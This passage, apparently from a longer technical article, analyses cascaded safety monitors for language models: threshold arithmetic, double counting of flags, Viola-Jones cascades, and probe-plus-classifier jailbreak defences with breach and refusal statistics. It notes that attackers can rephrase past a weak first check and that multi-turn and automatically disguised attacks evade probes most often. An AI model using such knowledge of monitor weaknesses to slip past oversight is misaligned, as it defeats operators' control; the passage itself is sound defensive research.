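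The same arithmetic applies to users of the invented service, where serial checking raises a false alarm on 0.05% of harmless exchanges. A user with 1,000 harmless exchanges has about a 39% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, and a user who works in security could have several while most users have none. An operator who tightens scrutiny of a user after any confirmed flag would eventually do so for many of the service's busiest harmless users.

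### Follow-up after incidental findings

When a scan made for another purpose shows something odd, doctors have to decide whether to pursue it. *A Just Standard* reports that UK Biobank, a large British health study, compared two ways of handling such findings in 1,000 healthy volunteers. When a radiologist reviewed every scan, 179 people had a finding that might be serious, and later examination confirmed a serious condition in 21. In the cheaper, serial procedure, the radiographers who took the scans flagged 66 people, and a radiologist then confirmed that 18 of them had a finding that might be serious, of whom five proved to have a serious condition.

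The serial procedure raised 13 false alarms, compared with 158 for the full review, but missed 16 of the 21 serious conditions that the full review found. Nearly everyone with a finding had a medical assessment, and many had investigations and procedures that turned out to be unnecessary. Some participants, mostly those whose finding was not serious, also reported harm to their emotional well-being, finances and work. Whether the full review was better depends on whether finding the additional serious conditions early helped, and *A Just Standard* expresses doubt that looking for such findings benefits participants overall.

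### Where the analogy fails

Tumours do not adapt to a screening test, so a stool test that misses some share of a certain kind of cancer will miss about the same share next year, and a programme can plan for that. A person trying to misuse a language model, however, can rephrase a request until it passes the first check. Serial testing makes this worse, because someone who gets past the weaker first check never faces the stronger one. An operator who measures sensitivity on last month's attacks may therefore overestimate it for next month's.

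Medicine also often has a reference standard, a method accurate enough to establish who was really ill. Ola and colleagues could count the cancers that each threshold missed because everyone in their study had a colonoscopy. The standard need not be perfect, because researchers can allow for its errors. When Fanshawe and colleagues allowed for the chance that hospital records had missed some cancers, their estimate of a stool test's sensitivity fell from 90% to about 82%, with a wide margin of error.

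An operator could try to copy the German study by running the stronger check on a random sample of exchanges that the first check cleared. In the running example, a sample of 9,500 cleared exchanges would contain only about one harmful exchange, and the stronger check would flag about 95 harmless ones along with it. Someone would then have to work out which of the 96 or so flagged exchanges was harmful, often without knowing what the user intended.

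## When a warning justifies a lower threshold for the next check

In the serial programmes that doctors use, the second test usually has a fixed threshold, and the first result decides only who takes it. An operator could go further and let the second check flag on weaker evidence once the first has flagged. The case for doing so has four premises:

- The first flag raises the odds that the exchange is harmful.
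- Between the old threshold and the lower one, the next check's scores still separate harmful exchanges from harmless ones.
- A miss and a false alarm cost what they did before the flag.
- The next check's score does not already include the information in the flag.

If all four premises hold, the operator should require less evidence from the next check than they would without the flag. The logic is hard to dispute, but any of the premises can be false for a real monitoring system.

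### The cost-based rule

Suppose the operator must decide whether to refuse an exchange that is harmful with probability p. Refusing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Letting it through has an expected cost of p times the cost of a miss. Refusing is cheaper when

p / (1 − p) > cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss

The left side is the odds of harm once all the evidence is in. By Bayes' rule, it equals the current odds, meaning those before the next check, times the likelihood ratio of the next result. Dividing both sides by the current odds gives the rule:

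act when likelihood ratio of the next result > (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) ÷ current odds

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) credits the general formula to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954 for signal detection theory, the study of how to tell signals from noise.

If a miss costs as much as 20 false alarms, the operator should act once the probability of harm passes 1 in 21, or 4.8%. That means refusing many exchanges that are probably harmless. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, defends the same kind of decision with the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate. In the running example, the ratio that the next result must exceed depends heavily on what the first check found:

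| First check | Current odds of harm | Likelihood ratio required |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 999 | about 50 |
| Flagged | 1 to 55.5 | 2.8 |
| Cleared | 1 to 9,490 | 475 |

A flag divides the requirement by 18, the flag's likelihood ratio. A clear result multiplies it by 9.5, so the reasoning that justifies more scrutiny after a flag also justifies less after a clear result. An operator who starts from the threshold suited to unscreened traffic, lowers it after flags and never raises it after clear results will get more false alarms than the costs justify.

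The stronger check's flag has an average ratio of 95. That is enough to act on if there was no first check, but not if the first check cleared the exchange. Running the stronger check on all the cleared exchanges would flag 95 harmful ones and about 9,490 harmless ones. Refusing every flagged exchange would do about five times as much harm as it prevented, so only an unusually high score on the stronger check should lead to refusing an exchange that the first check cleared.

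The 9.5 comes from a first check that clears only 10% of harmful exchanges, but an attacker who has practised against that check will pass far more often. If the attacker's requests passed as often as harmless ones, a clear result would be no evidence that a request was harmless, so it should not raise the next threshold.

A flag can be weak evidence too. Suppose the first check flags 50% of harmless exchanges from security professionals because they routinely discuss ransomware. Its flag then has a ratio of 1.8 for that group instead of 18. If harm is as rare among them as elsewhere, the requirement falls only from 50 to about 28. An operator who applied the general figure of 2.8 would use a far laxer standard of evidence for them than their flags justify.

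Many operators would struggle to say how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one miss. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a paper on blocking unsafe actions by AI agents, considers an operator who instead sets a limit on the share of violations missed. Among all rules that meet this limit, a likelihood-ratio threshold blocks the fewest permitted actions. With two independent checks, the operator would compare the product of their ratios with a single threshold, so a first flag would still divide the ratio needed from the second check by 18. The size of this adjustment depends on how informative the flag is, while the starting threshold depends on base rates and the harm from each kind of error.

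### The trade-off at a lower threshold

Lowering a threshold changes the outcome only for cases that score between the new threshold and the old one. Suppose the operator lowers the stronger check's threshold on flagged exchanges until its sensitivity rises from 95% to 99% and its false positive rate from 1% to 5%. The check now catches 891 of the 900 harmful exchanges instead of 855, a gain of 36, but it also flags 1,998 more of the 49,950 harmless ones. That is about 55 more false alarms for each additional harmful exchange caught, so the lower threshold is worthwhile only if a miss is worse than about 55 false alarms. If the operator considers a miss as bad as 20 false alarms, the original threshold is better.

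This is consistent with the rule, because the scores added by the looser setting have a ratio of only 1, below the required 2.8. The looser setting adds 4% of the harmful exchanges and 4% of the harmless ones, so the added scores are no evidence either way. The operator could have got the same 36 catches and 1,998 false alarms, on average, by flagging 4% of these exchanges at random. A flag at the looser setting still has an average ratio of about 20 (99% divided by 5%), but that average includes all the high scores that the check would have flagged anyway.

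A smaller reduction in the threshold might still be worthwhile. Suppose an intermediate setting has a sensitivity of 97% and a false positive rate of 1.5%. Compared with the strict setting, it flags another 2% of harmful exchanges and another 0.5% of harmless ones, so a harmful exchange is four times as likely as a harmless one to score in the added range. Among exchanges that the first check flagged, the change gains 18 catches for about 250 false alarms, or 14 per catch, which is worthwhile if one catch justifies 20 false alarms. Without a first check, the same change across all traffic would gain 20 catches for 4,995 false alarms, or about 250 per catch, so the intermediate setting is worthwhile only after a first flag.

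The table compares these settings with running the stronger check on everything. One unit of computing is the amount needed to run the first check once. In the last column, each miss counts as 20 false alarms.

| Use of the stronger check | Harmful exchanges caught | False alarms | Computing cost | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged exchanges, strict setting | 855 | about 500 | 6.1 million | 3,400 |
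| Flagged exchanges, intermediate setting | 873 | about 750 | 6.1 million | 3,290 |
| Flagged exchanges, loose setting | 891 | about 2,500 | 6.1 million | 4,680 |
| All exchanges, strict setting | 950 | 9,990 | 100 million | 10,990 |

Lowering the threshold takes no extra computing, because the stronger check still runs on the same 50,850 exchanges. Running the stronger check on every exchange catches 95 more harmful ones than the strict two-stage version, but it raises about 100 more false alarms for each additional catch and takes about 16 times as much computing. If one miss were as bad as 100 false alarms, the errors from those two arrangements would be about equally bad, and the loose two-stage version would do better than both.

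It can be right to act on a score that is slight evidence against harm, if the current odds of harm are high enough or a miss is bad enough compared with a false alarm. Swets and colleagues illustrate this with mammograms, although they don't put it that way. A strict threshold catches 80% of cancers and wrongly flags 20% of healthy women, while a lenient one catches 95% and wrongly flags 50%. The lenient threshold adds 15% of the women with cancer and 30% of those without, so the added results are half as likely in women with cancer as in women without it.

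An operator therefore needs to know how the stronger check performs near the proposed threshold, where there may be few harmful examples to measure. In the running example, the argument for the intermediate setting depends entirely on 18 harmful exchanges in a million.

### When the flag changes the costs

A flag can also indicate how bad a miss would be. If the first check looks for discussion of biological weapons, a miss in the exchanges it flags could be far worse than average, which is another reason to lower the threshold for the next check. *Removable Defects* (2026) treats the choice between acting and escalating as a cost problem. It calls the threshold an economic quantity and argues that a system is badly built if nobody can reset its threshold as the stakes rise.

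False alarms can also become more harmful. A hospital administrator might tolerate one interruption but abandon the service after three. If a false alarm does three times as much harm once a user has had one, the ratio required after a flag rises from 2.8 to 8.3. The required ratio also rises when human reviewers are at capacity, because every extra false alarm displaces another case.

"The cost of a miss" in the rule means how much worse it is to miss a harmful exchange than to catch it. If half of the people the operator refuses rephrase their request and get what they wanted, catching a harmful exchange prevents only half the damage. A miss is then as bad as 10 false alarms instead of 20, and the required ratio after a flag doubles to 5.6.

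The cost of a false alarm also depends on what the operator does with a flag. For a monitor on a system that drafts replies to customers, *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) puts the cost of a misdirected reply at $50 and the cost of having a senior employee check a correct one at $0.42. At those prices, a draft deserves a check once the chance of an error passes about 0.8%. Every exchange flagged by the first check in the running example has a 1.8% chance of harm, so it would qualify for a review at these prices but not for refusal at the 20-to-1 ratio. An operator can therefore set a lower threshold for review than for refusal.

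The same paper supports the claim that the threshold for flagging a draft should depend on how likely errors are, even when costs stay fixed. Under its main assumptions, it recommends a single detector. When 20% of drafts contain errors, the cheapest option is to use two detectors and flag a draft if either one does, which is more sensitive.

### Counting the flag twice

After a flag, the threshold for the next check should fall if that check's score measures only the new evidence. If the score is instead the probability of harm given everything so far, including the flag, the threshold should stay at 4.8%. The flag has already raised that score, so lowering the threshold too would count the flag twice.

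In the running example, this mistake would divide the required ratio by 18 a second time, from 2.8 to about 0.15. The operator would then act on results that a harmless exchange is more than six times as likely as a harmful one to produce. That would make sense only if a miss were 360 times as bad as a false alarm.

The most obvious form of this mistake is to give the later check the first score as an input and also lower its threshold. The operator can also make the mistake, less obviously, through the data used to calibrate the later check, which means adjusting its scores until they match the observed frequency of harm. Elkan proves a formula for converting a probability that is correct at one base rate into one that is correct at another. In odds form, the operator multiplies by the new prior odds and divides by the old ones. If the operator calibrated the later check on all traffic,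 a flag from it would mean, on average, an 8.7% chance of harm. Among exchanges the first check had flagged, the conversion raises this to 63%. But if the operator calibrated the later check on flagged exchanges, its scores already reflect the higher base rate and need no further adjustment.

Elkan's formula assumes that only the base rate differs between the two populations. Flagged traffic may violate that assumption, because the harmless exchanges that the first check flags probably look more suspicious than harmless exchanges in general.

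Double counting can also happen when neither check receives the other's score, because both may read the same features of the text. In the extreme case, the second check is an exact copy of the first. It flags everything the first flagged, so the probability of harm stays at 1.8%. An operator who treated the two flags as independent would multiply the odds by 18 twice and arrive at a probability of 24%. Swets and colleagues warn that including the same information twice artificially doubles its impact. Elkan describes a similar fault in naive Bayes classifiers, which treat features as independent within each class. These classifiers tend to rank cases correctly, but their probabilities are usually too extreme, so Elkan recommends finding the best threshold by experiment.

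When two checks have correlated errors, the relevant likelihood ratio is calculated only on exchanges that the first check flagged. It compares how often the second result occurs among the harmful ones with how often it occurs among the harmless ones. *Distributed Detection and Estimation in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) makes the corresponding point about two sensors. When their observations are dependent, the threshold for one sensor varies with what it observes, and the formula simplifies only when the observations are independent. An operator should therefore measure the second check on flagged exchanges, since its accuracy on all traffic can be misleading.

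The same problem arises with human reviewers. Under forensic guidance from the US Department of Justice, background information is relevant to an examiner's task only if it helps the examiner assess the physical evidence itself. For example, a bloodstain analyst may need to know where the blood was. By that standard, a reviewer should judge the exchange without hearing about the flag if the operator will later combine the reviewer's verdict with the first score.

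### Lowering the threshold or adding the score

Done correctly, lowering the next threshold and adding the first result to the next score lead to identical decisions. This is easiest to see with logarithms, which turn the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. For two conditionally independent checks, the operator should act when

log LR₁ + log LR₂ > log(cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) − log(prior odds)

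where LR₁ and LR₂ are the likelihood ratios of the two results. Moving log LR₁ to the right side turns added evidence into a lower threshold for the second check. In the running example the right side is 3.91, using natural logarithms, and a first flag is worth log 18, or 2.89. The operator can add 2.89 to the second score and keep the threshold at 3.91, or leave the score alone and lower the threshold to 1.02, but should not do both.

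Lowering the threshold for the next check is equivalent to adding the first check's score only if a stronger first result lowers the threshold more. A fixed drop after every flag does not meet this condition.

Anthropic's combined score can be read either way. It weights the probe at 0.55 and the larger classifier at 0.45, so each additional point from the probe lowers the score needed from the classifier by about 1.2 points. In earlier tests of a similar pair, Cunningham and colleagues found that equal weights were close to the best, and that the combination let fewer attacks through than either classifier did alone. Equal weights are equivalent to simple addition, because halving both scores makes no difference if the operator also halves the threshold. But the researchers chose the weights by measuring performance on jailbreak attempts, which is safer than assuming that the scores are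 true log-likelihood ratios.

That assumption often fails. *The BOSARIS Toolkit* (2013), a guide to software for evaluating and calibrating classifier scores, gives the same logarithmic threshold and warns that applying it to raw scores usually leads to poor decisions. A language model's suspicion rating of 8 out of 10 has no fixed meaning as evidence. The operator needs to check how often harmful and harmless exchanges receive each rating to know whether lowering the threshold from 8 to 6 is far too much or too little.

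### Who makes the final decision

The rule assumes that the later check makes the final decision. *Optimal Inference for Distributed Detection* (2016) studies this arrangement as a chain of sensors. Each sensor uses its own observation and the previous sensor's decision, and the last sensor's decision is final. If the observations are conditionally independent and each sensor passes on a single yes or no, the best rule for each sensor is again a likelihood-ratio test.

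An early warning may not justify a lower threshold for later checks if the system pools all the checks' votes afterwards. *Distributed Hypothesis Testing with Social Learning and Symmetric Fusion* (Rhim and Goyal, 2014) considers decision-makers who vote in turn, can see earlier votes and have equal weight in the final count. If their evidence is independent and of equal quality, the best rule for each voter ignores the earlier votes. An earlier flag is evidence of harm, but it also brings the count closer to the number needed for action, which makes another mistaken flag riskier, and these two effects cancel. An operator who requires three flags out of five similar checks therefore should not lower the later thresholds after an early flag, since the count already includes it.

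Rhim and Goyal also find that seeing earlier votes is useless when action requires unanimity, even if the voters' evidence differs in quality. Serial testing works this way because the operator acts only if both checks flag. The second check's result matters only when the first has flagged, so the operator can set the second check's threshold for flagged cases in advance and never change it. That threshold should still be lower than it would be if the second check were used alone.

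With unequal checks and a less demanding voting rule, knowing the earlier votes can improve the result.

The first check's threshold also matters. Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled systems, such as an aircraft flight deck, in which an automatic alarm and the person who responds to it make partly correlated errors. They found that the best setting for the alarm alone was not the best for the two together, and that designers could gain a lot by accounting for the person's workload. A first check that flags more exchanges catches more harm, but each flag is then weaker evidence and justifies a smaller reduction in the next threshold.

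People don't necessarily make that adjustment well. In *Leaving money on the table*, 127 participants tried to detect a signal with and without a diagnostic aid. With the aid, they fell furthest short of the best possible performance when it was most reliable, because they did not increase their reliance on it enough. A reviewer who is told about a flag may therefore give it too little weight, although in theory the danger is giving it too much. An operator who wants the flag to have a particular weight would do better to combine the scores with a formula than to leave the adjustment to the reviewer.

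## Cascaded classifiers and when to call the stronger check

A program that looks for faces in photographs has an extreme version of the monitoring problem, because almost nothing it examines is a face. It checks small windows of each image at every position and at many sizes. One standard test set of 130 photographs yields about 75 million windows and only 507 faces. Viola and Jones (2001), in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features*, made the search fast enough for live video by arranging classifiers in a cascade. Each stage passes only the windows that might contain a face to the next stage, which needs more computation. Recent monitors for language models borrow this design, but their builders disagree about which cases should go to the stronger check.

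### Face detection in stages

The classifiers compare the brightness of neighbouring rectangles, since the eyes, for example, are usually darker than the bridge of the nose. Viola and Jones built one classifier from just two such comparisons and lowered its threshold until it passed every face in a validation set, along with 40% of the non-face windows. It can't detect faces usefully on its own, but it rejects the other 60% of non-face windows using about 60 processor instructions each. The full detector has 38 stages and 6,061 comparisons, but it computed an average of only ten comparisons per window because the first two stages rejected most windows.

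As in serial testing, the sensitivities of the stages multiply, and so do their false positive rates.

Viola and Jones (2004), in *Robust Real-Time Face Detection*, give the example of ten stages that each pass 99% of faces and 30% of other image windows. Together, the stages keep about 90% of faces (0.99¹⁰) and wrongly accept about 0.0006% of other windows (0.3¹⁰).

For each stage, a sensitivity of 99% is much harder to achieve than a false positive rate of 30%. If ten stages each had the 90% sensitivity of the first check in the running example, together they would catch only 35% of faces. Early stages therefore need very high sensitivity, and the designer can leave most false alarms for later stages to filter out.

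Ordinary training does not produce classifiers like this. Viola and Jones point out in *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade* that learning algorithms are usually designed to minimize overall error, not to reach extremely high detection rates. On the invented service, a check that never flagged anything would be right about 99.9% of the exchanges.

The face detector's results also show the limit of loosening a later threshold. The detector found 91.4% of the faces, with 50 false detections among the 75 million windows. Loosening the last stage finds more faces, but only those that the earlier stages passed. To find more than that, the designer has to remove the last stage and loosen the one before it.

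The operator of the invented service could likewise loosen the first check to flag 97% of harmful exchanges and 15% of harmless ones. If the stronger check keeps its strict threshold and its usual accuracy, the two together catch about 922 harmful exchanges instead of 855 and raise about 1,500 false alarms instead of 500. With each miss counted as 20 false alarms, the error total falls from the equivalent of 3,400 false alarms to about 3,070, which is also lower than the 3,290 from the stronger check's intermediate setting. But computing rises from 6.1 million units to 16.1 million.

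That increase follows from a formula in the 2004 paper. If cᵢ is the cost of running stage i once and pᵢ is the share of cases that it passes, then:

average cost per case = c₁ + c₂p₁ + c₃p₁p₂ + …

When the target is rare, almost everything a stage passes on is a false positive. The first stage's false positive rate therefore largely determines how much computing the second stage uses.

The product rule for cascades, unlike the serial formulas from medicine, does not assume independent errors, because each rate counts only the cases that reach that stage. Later stages receive only the windows that earlier stages accepted as possible faces, and Viola and Jones found that these later stages have higher false positive rates for the same sensitivity. If the stronger check in the running example wrongly flagged 3% of the harmless exchanges it received, instead of 1%, the predictive value after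 both checks would fall from 63% to 36%.

Viola and Jones dealt with this by running the partly built detector over images without faces and using its false positives as the next stage's negative examples. The last stages could therefore train on a few thousand hard windows drawn, in effect, from hundreds of millions. An operator could similarly train the stronger check on harmless exchanges that the first check flagged, which would prepare it better than random traffic.

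Splitting a classifier into stages does not have to make it less accurate. In a small experiment, Viola and Jones compared a single 200-feature classifier with a cascade of ten 20-feature classifiers. The two did not differ significantly in accuracy, but the cascade was nearly ten times as fast.

### Carrying scores forward

The original cascade discards each stage's score once the window passes that stage. Suppose each of three stages rejects a window with a score below zero. A window that scores 3, 2.5 and −0.2 is rejected at the last stage despite strong evidence from the first two, while one that scores 0.1 at every stage passes with hardly any evidence.

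A soft cascade keeps a running total instead. In *Robust Object Detection via Soft Cascade* (Bourdev and Brandt, 2005), the detector is one long classifier without separate stages. It adds up weighted scores and stops as soon as the total falls below the rejection threshold for that point in the sequence. The window with strong early evidence has a total of 5.3 and can stay in the running after one slightly negative result, while the one with a total of 0.3 can be dropped. Bourdev and Brandt matched the accuracy and speed of the best published detectors with fewer features. They could also quickly adjust a detector to meet a target for sensitivity, false positives or speed.

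Viola and Jones had considered stopping a single large classifier early based on partial sums. They objected that such a classifier could practically be trained on perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 negative examples, far fewer than a cascade can search for hard cases. This is a reason to collect hard examples in stages, but it does not justify discarding the scores when the detector runs.

In *WaldBoost*, Šochman and Matas (2005) judge a decision by both its errors and the time it takes. They set the rejection thresholds using the sequential probability ratio test, a statistical rule for stopping once the accumulated evidence is strong enough. This ties each early rejection to an error rate the designer has agreed to tolerate.

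### Anthropic's two cascades

Jailbreaks are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's researchers built two cascades to stop them in requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They started from a single classifier that judged each response together with its prompt. It worked better than an earlier pair that judged prompts and responses separately, but cost 50% more to run.

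The first cascade used the earlier design, with a small language model in front of a larger classifier. Following the rule for early stages, Cunningham and colleagues set the smaller model's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of known attacks from internal testing. The smaller model escalated about 10% of traffic, and the total cost fell by a factor of 5.4.

Part of that saving came from replacing the larger classifier with a newer, more efficient one, which alone cut the cost by two-thirds. The smaller model ran on all traffic, so it accounted for about 77% of the remaining cost. Even if it had escalated nothing, the system would still have cost a third as much as running the larger classifier on everything.

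The production version replaced the smaller language model with a probe. A probe that reads every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (the unit of text a model processes), compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter model. Nearly all of the cascade's computation is then the larger classifier's work on the 5.5% of traffic that the probe escalates. The average computation per exchange falls from about 0.43 of a run of the larger classifier (a third for the smaller model plus a tenth for the larger one) to 0.055. This matches the eightfold saving that Cunningham and colleagues report over the first cascade, and brings the total saving over the original single classifier to more than fortyfold. Anthropic puts the added computing at roughly 1% of the cost of serving its Claude Opus 4.0 model.

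The table compares the systems. A serious breach is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost (earlier pair = 100) | Serious breaches per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair of classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier on everything | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
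| Small model, then larger classifier | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then combined score | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The first stage can flag so much because it escalates exchanges instead of refusing them. A false alarm then triggers only one run of the larger classifier, and the user need never know. If the first stage refused exchanges by itself, each false alarm would turn away a user, so the operator would have to set a strict threshold and accept more misses. Escalation also made it tolerable that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did.

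The first check can flag freely only up to a point. In the running example, each additional percentage point of harmless traffic it flags adds about a million units of computing to a total of 6.1 million and gives the stronger check 9,990 more chances to make a mistake.

Anthropic compares the final system's 0.05% refusal rate with 0.38% for its first published system, which overstates how much cascading reduced refusals. When its researchers later implemented the first system's two-classifier design again, it refused only 0.073% of exchanges, and the single classifier had already reached 0.038% without a cascade. The cascades mainly kept refusals low while using much less compute. The rate of wrongful refusals may also be lower than 0.05%, since some of the refused exchanges may have been harmful.

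The security results are encouraging but rest on few events. Testers found one serious breach of the production version in about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, compared with five in 569,000 attempts on the first cascade. If attempts are independent, the first cascade's rate would give nearly an even chance of one breach or none in 198,000 attempts, so the production version may be no more secure. Nobody found a jailbreak of the production version that answered all eight questions at half the unprotected level of detail. Participants in the bounty programme had not found one for the first cascade either, but expert testers outside it later did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

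A better test of escalation itself used a fixed set of about 7,000 jailbreak attempts. Running the larger classifier only on exchanges the probe selected, and averaging the two scores, stopped more attacks than running the larger classifier on everything, at about a hundredth of the cost. A cascade that discarded the probe's score could not have done this, because the larger classifier would have given the same scores on the selected exchanges and would not have run on the rest. The gain came from the probe's score, which is a strong argument for using it in the final decision.

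### When a call can change the decision

Anthropic's probe escalates the exchanges with the highest scores. Suspicion is a natural reason to call the stronger check, but the call is worth making only if its result could change what the operator does.

In the running example, a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, so the operator refuses an exchange once the probability of harm passes 4.8%. A flag from the stronger check multiplies the odds of harm by 95, and a clear result multiplies them by about 0.05 (5% divided by 99%). If the probability after the first check is below about 0.05%, even a flag from the stronger check leaves it under 4.8%, so the operator allows the exchange either way. If it is above about 50%, even a clear result leaves it over 4.8%, so the operator refuses either way.

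Between those points, the stronger check reduces the expected loss from errors. Allowing an exchange with a 1.8% probability of harm has an expected loss equivalent to about 0.35 false alarms. Following the stronger check's verdict lowers this to about 0.03, a reduction of roughly 0.33.

| Probability of harm after the first check | Decision without a call | Expected saving from a call, in false alarms |
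|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (first check cleared) | Allow | 0 |
| 1.8% (first check flagged) | Allow | 0.33 |
| 4.8% | Either | 0.90 |
| 10% | Refuse | 0.79 |
| 30% | Refuse | 0.39 |
| 50% or more | Refuse | 0 |

Calling the stronger check is most valuable at a score of 4.8%, where the operator is indifferent between allowing and refusing. Escalating the highest scores first would spend money on cases that were already settled, and escalating scores near 50% would also achieve almost nothing.

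When harm is rare, however, escalating the most suspicious exchanges is close to the best policy. An exchange on the invented service reaches a 50% probability of harm only if the first check's result multiplies its odds by about 1,000. Almost every flag is much weaker evidence than that, so few exchanges are so suspicious that the stronger check wouldn't help. If half of all exchanges were harmful, an average flag would raise the probability of harm to 95%, and the operator could refuse most flagged exchanges without calling the stronger check.

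These figures are based on the assumption that the stronger check is equally accurate whatever the first check's score. If it is less accurate on some kinds of exchange, calling it can help much more on one exchange than on another with the same probability of harm.

### Routing by uncertainty

The usual alternative to escalating on suspicion is to call the stronger check when the first one's result is uncertain. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) provides the baseline for much of the later work. Its probes are meant to detect "high-stakes" interactions, in which a model's output could lead to serious harm. This category is broader than misuse and includes, for example, a patient's request for medical advice.

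At a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%. Neither would be good enough to use alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. The probe caught far more at false positive rates of 20–40%, which are acceptable if a flag only triggers further analysis.

McKenzie and colleagues rank a batch of cases by the probe's score and send a fixed percentage, those nearest the middle of the ranking, to the language model. They then average the probe's and the language model's scores for those cases. They also tried selecting from the top and bottom of the ranking, but the middle gave more consistent results. With the same amount of compute, the combination did better than either method alone, even with some language models that were worse than the probe on their own.

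The middle of the ranking is a sensible place to look for uncertainty in their test sets, which are half high-stakes and half low-stakes. In ordinary traffic, harm is rare, so the middle-ranked exchange is plainly harmless. The first check in the running example flags the top 5% of scores, so a selection that spread out evenly from the middle would have to include about 90% of traffic before it reached a flagged exchange. An operator who copied the method unchanged would send the most ordinary conversations to the stronger check.

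Kramár and colleagues avoid the problem in their cascade for detecting cyber misuse of Gemini, which consults a language model only when the probe's score falls between two thresholds. They first tried a range centered on the probe's usual threshold, then let the two limits move independently, which allows the range to cover the scores where the language model helps most.

Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast general-purpose language model, gave a lower error than using the probe or Flash alone. A cascade of the two could beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. But the error bars are wide and overlap for most settings. Past some point, sending more cases to Flash made the results worse.

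The probe's and Flash's separate error rates help to explain why:

| Kind of input | Probe wrong | Flash wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests, harmless | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Security requests that resemble attacks, harmless | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks using known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks spread over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks disguised by automated testing | 42.5% | 20.7% |

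Flash was a stronger check than the probe for some kinds of input and a weaker one for others. It wrongly flagged harmless security requests that look like attacks about twice as often as the probe did, and these are exactly the cases where an operator would want a second opinion. The administrator who asks how ransomware spreads across a hospital might well be better off if the request is not escalated. In the cascade, Flash still did better than the larger, more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of cost.

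The best width for the band also depends on how the designer weighs errors. Kramár and colleagues gave the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the rate of missed attacks. But these weights apply to rates rather than individual errors, and harmless exchanges vastly outnumber harmful ones. On the invented service, one miss changes the miss rate about 1,000 times as much as one false alarm changes the false positive rate, so the same weights would make a miss count about 100 times as much as a false alarm.

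A monitor can also call the stronger check after several uncertain readings. *D²-Monitor* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for diffusion language models, which write a whole passage at once and refine it in repeated steps. A small probe reads the model's activations at each step, and the monitor counts how often the probe's score falls close to the boundary between safe and unsafe. If the count is high enough, a more complex probe takes over.

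The number of hesitations predicted the small probe's mistakes much better than whether it had hesitated at all. The probe's F1 score, which combines sensitivity and predictive value, was 10–14 points lower on passages with any hesitation than on those with none. The gap was about 30 points between the passages with the least and the most hesitation. Liu and colleagues train the second probe only on passages where the first hesitated, much as Viola and Jones trained later stages on the mistakes of earlier ones. But predicting the first probe's mistakes more accurately does not establish that the second probe will be right on those passages.

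### Routing by expected benefit

*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) predicts how much the stronger check, which it calls the expert, would improve on the probe's answer. The paper begins with two cases that uncertainty-based routing gets wrong.

One is a radiology report on a wrist. The probe correctly scored it as low-stakes, at 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. But that score was close to the middle of its batch, so the report ranked 24th out of 128 for uncertainty and went to the expert, which wrongly scored it close to 1. In the other case, a user asked how to damage someone's car. The probe was confidently wrong, so the request ranked only 100th for uncertainty and never reached the expert, which would have classified it correctly.

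Pona and colleagues define the delegation value of a case as:

delegation value = expert's probability for the correct label − probe's probability for the correct label

The delegation value is positive when replacing the probe's score with the expert's would move the answer towards the truth. The probe gave the wrist report about a 95% probability of being low-stakes, and the expert gave it almost 0%, so the delegation value was −0.95. For the request about the car, it was close to +1.

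The correct label for a new exchange is unknown, so the system has to estimate the delegation value. Pona and colleagues run the probe and the expert on labelled examples, calculate the value for each, and train a second probe to predict it from the monitored model's activations. The second probe adds very little computation and lets the system decide whether to call the expert as each exchange arrives, whereas McKenzie and colleagues' method has to rank a whole batch.

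They also tried a simpler target that recorded only whether the expert would correct a wrong answer. The continuous value worked better, particularly with a weak expert, perhaps because it distinguishes a large improvement from a small one.

The remaining choice is how high the predicted value must be to justify a call. Pona and colleagues use a procedure called Learn-then-Test:

1. On one part of the labelled data, they measure the cost and accuracy of up to 100 candidate thresholds, and discard any that another threshold beats on both.
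2. On a separate part, they test the remaining thresholds in order, from the one that calls the expert least to the one that calls it most. Each test asks whether the data rule out a true call rate above the budget.
3. They stop at the first threshold that fails, and choose the most accurate of those that passed.

With the settings in the paper, this gives at least a 90% chance that the true rate of calls is within the budget. The guarantee is "finite-sample", meaning that it holds for the calibration set's actual size and doesn't assume unlimited data. In 500 random splits of the data with a budget of 30%, the system exceeded its budget 3–4% of the time. The procedure can also be reversed to guarantee a level of accuracy with as few calls as possible.

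Pona and colleagues tested the system on four of the datasets from McKenzie and colleagues, which cover harmful online conversations, clinical notes, doctor-patient dialogues, and software tool use. With a strong expert and a budget of 35%, it beat uncertainty-based routing by 2.8 percentage points in accuracy and 4.0 points in AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen high-stakes case scores higher than a randomly chosen low-stakes one.

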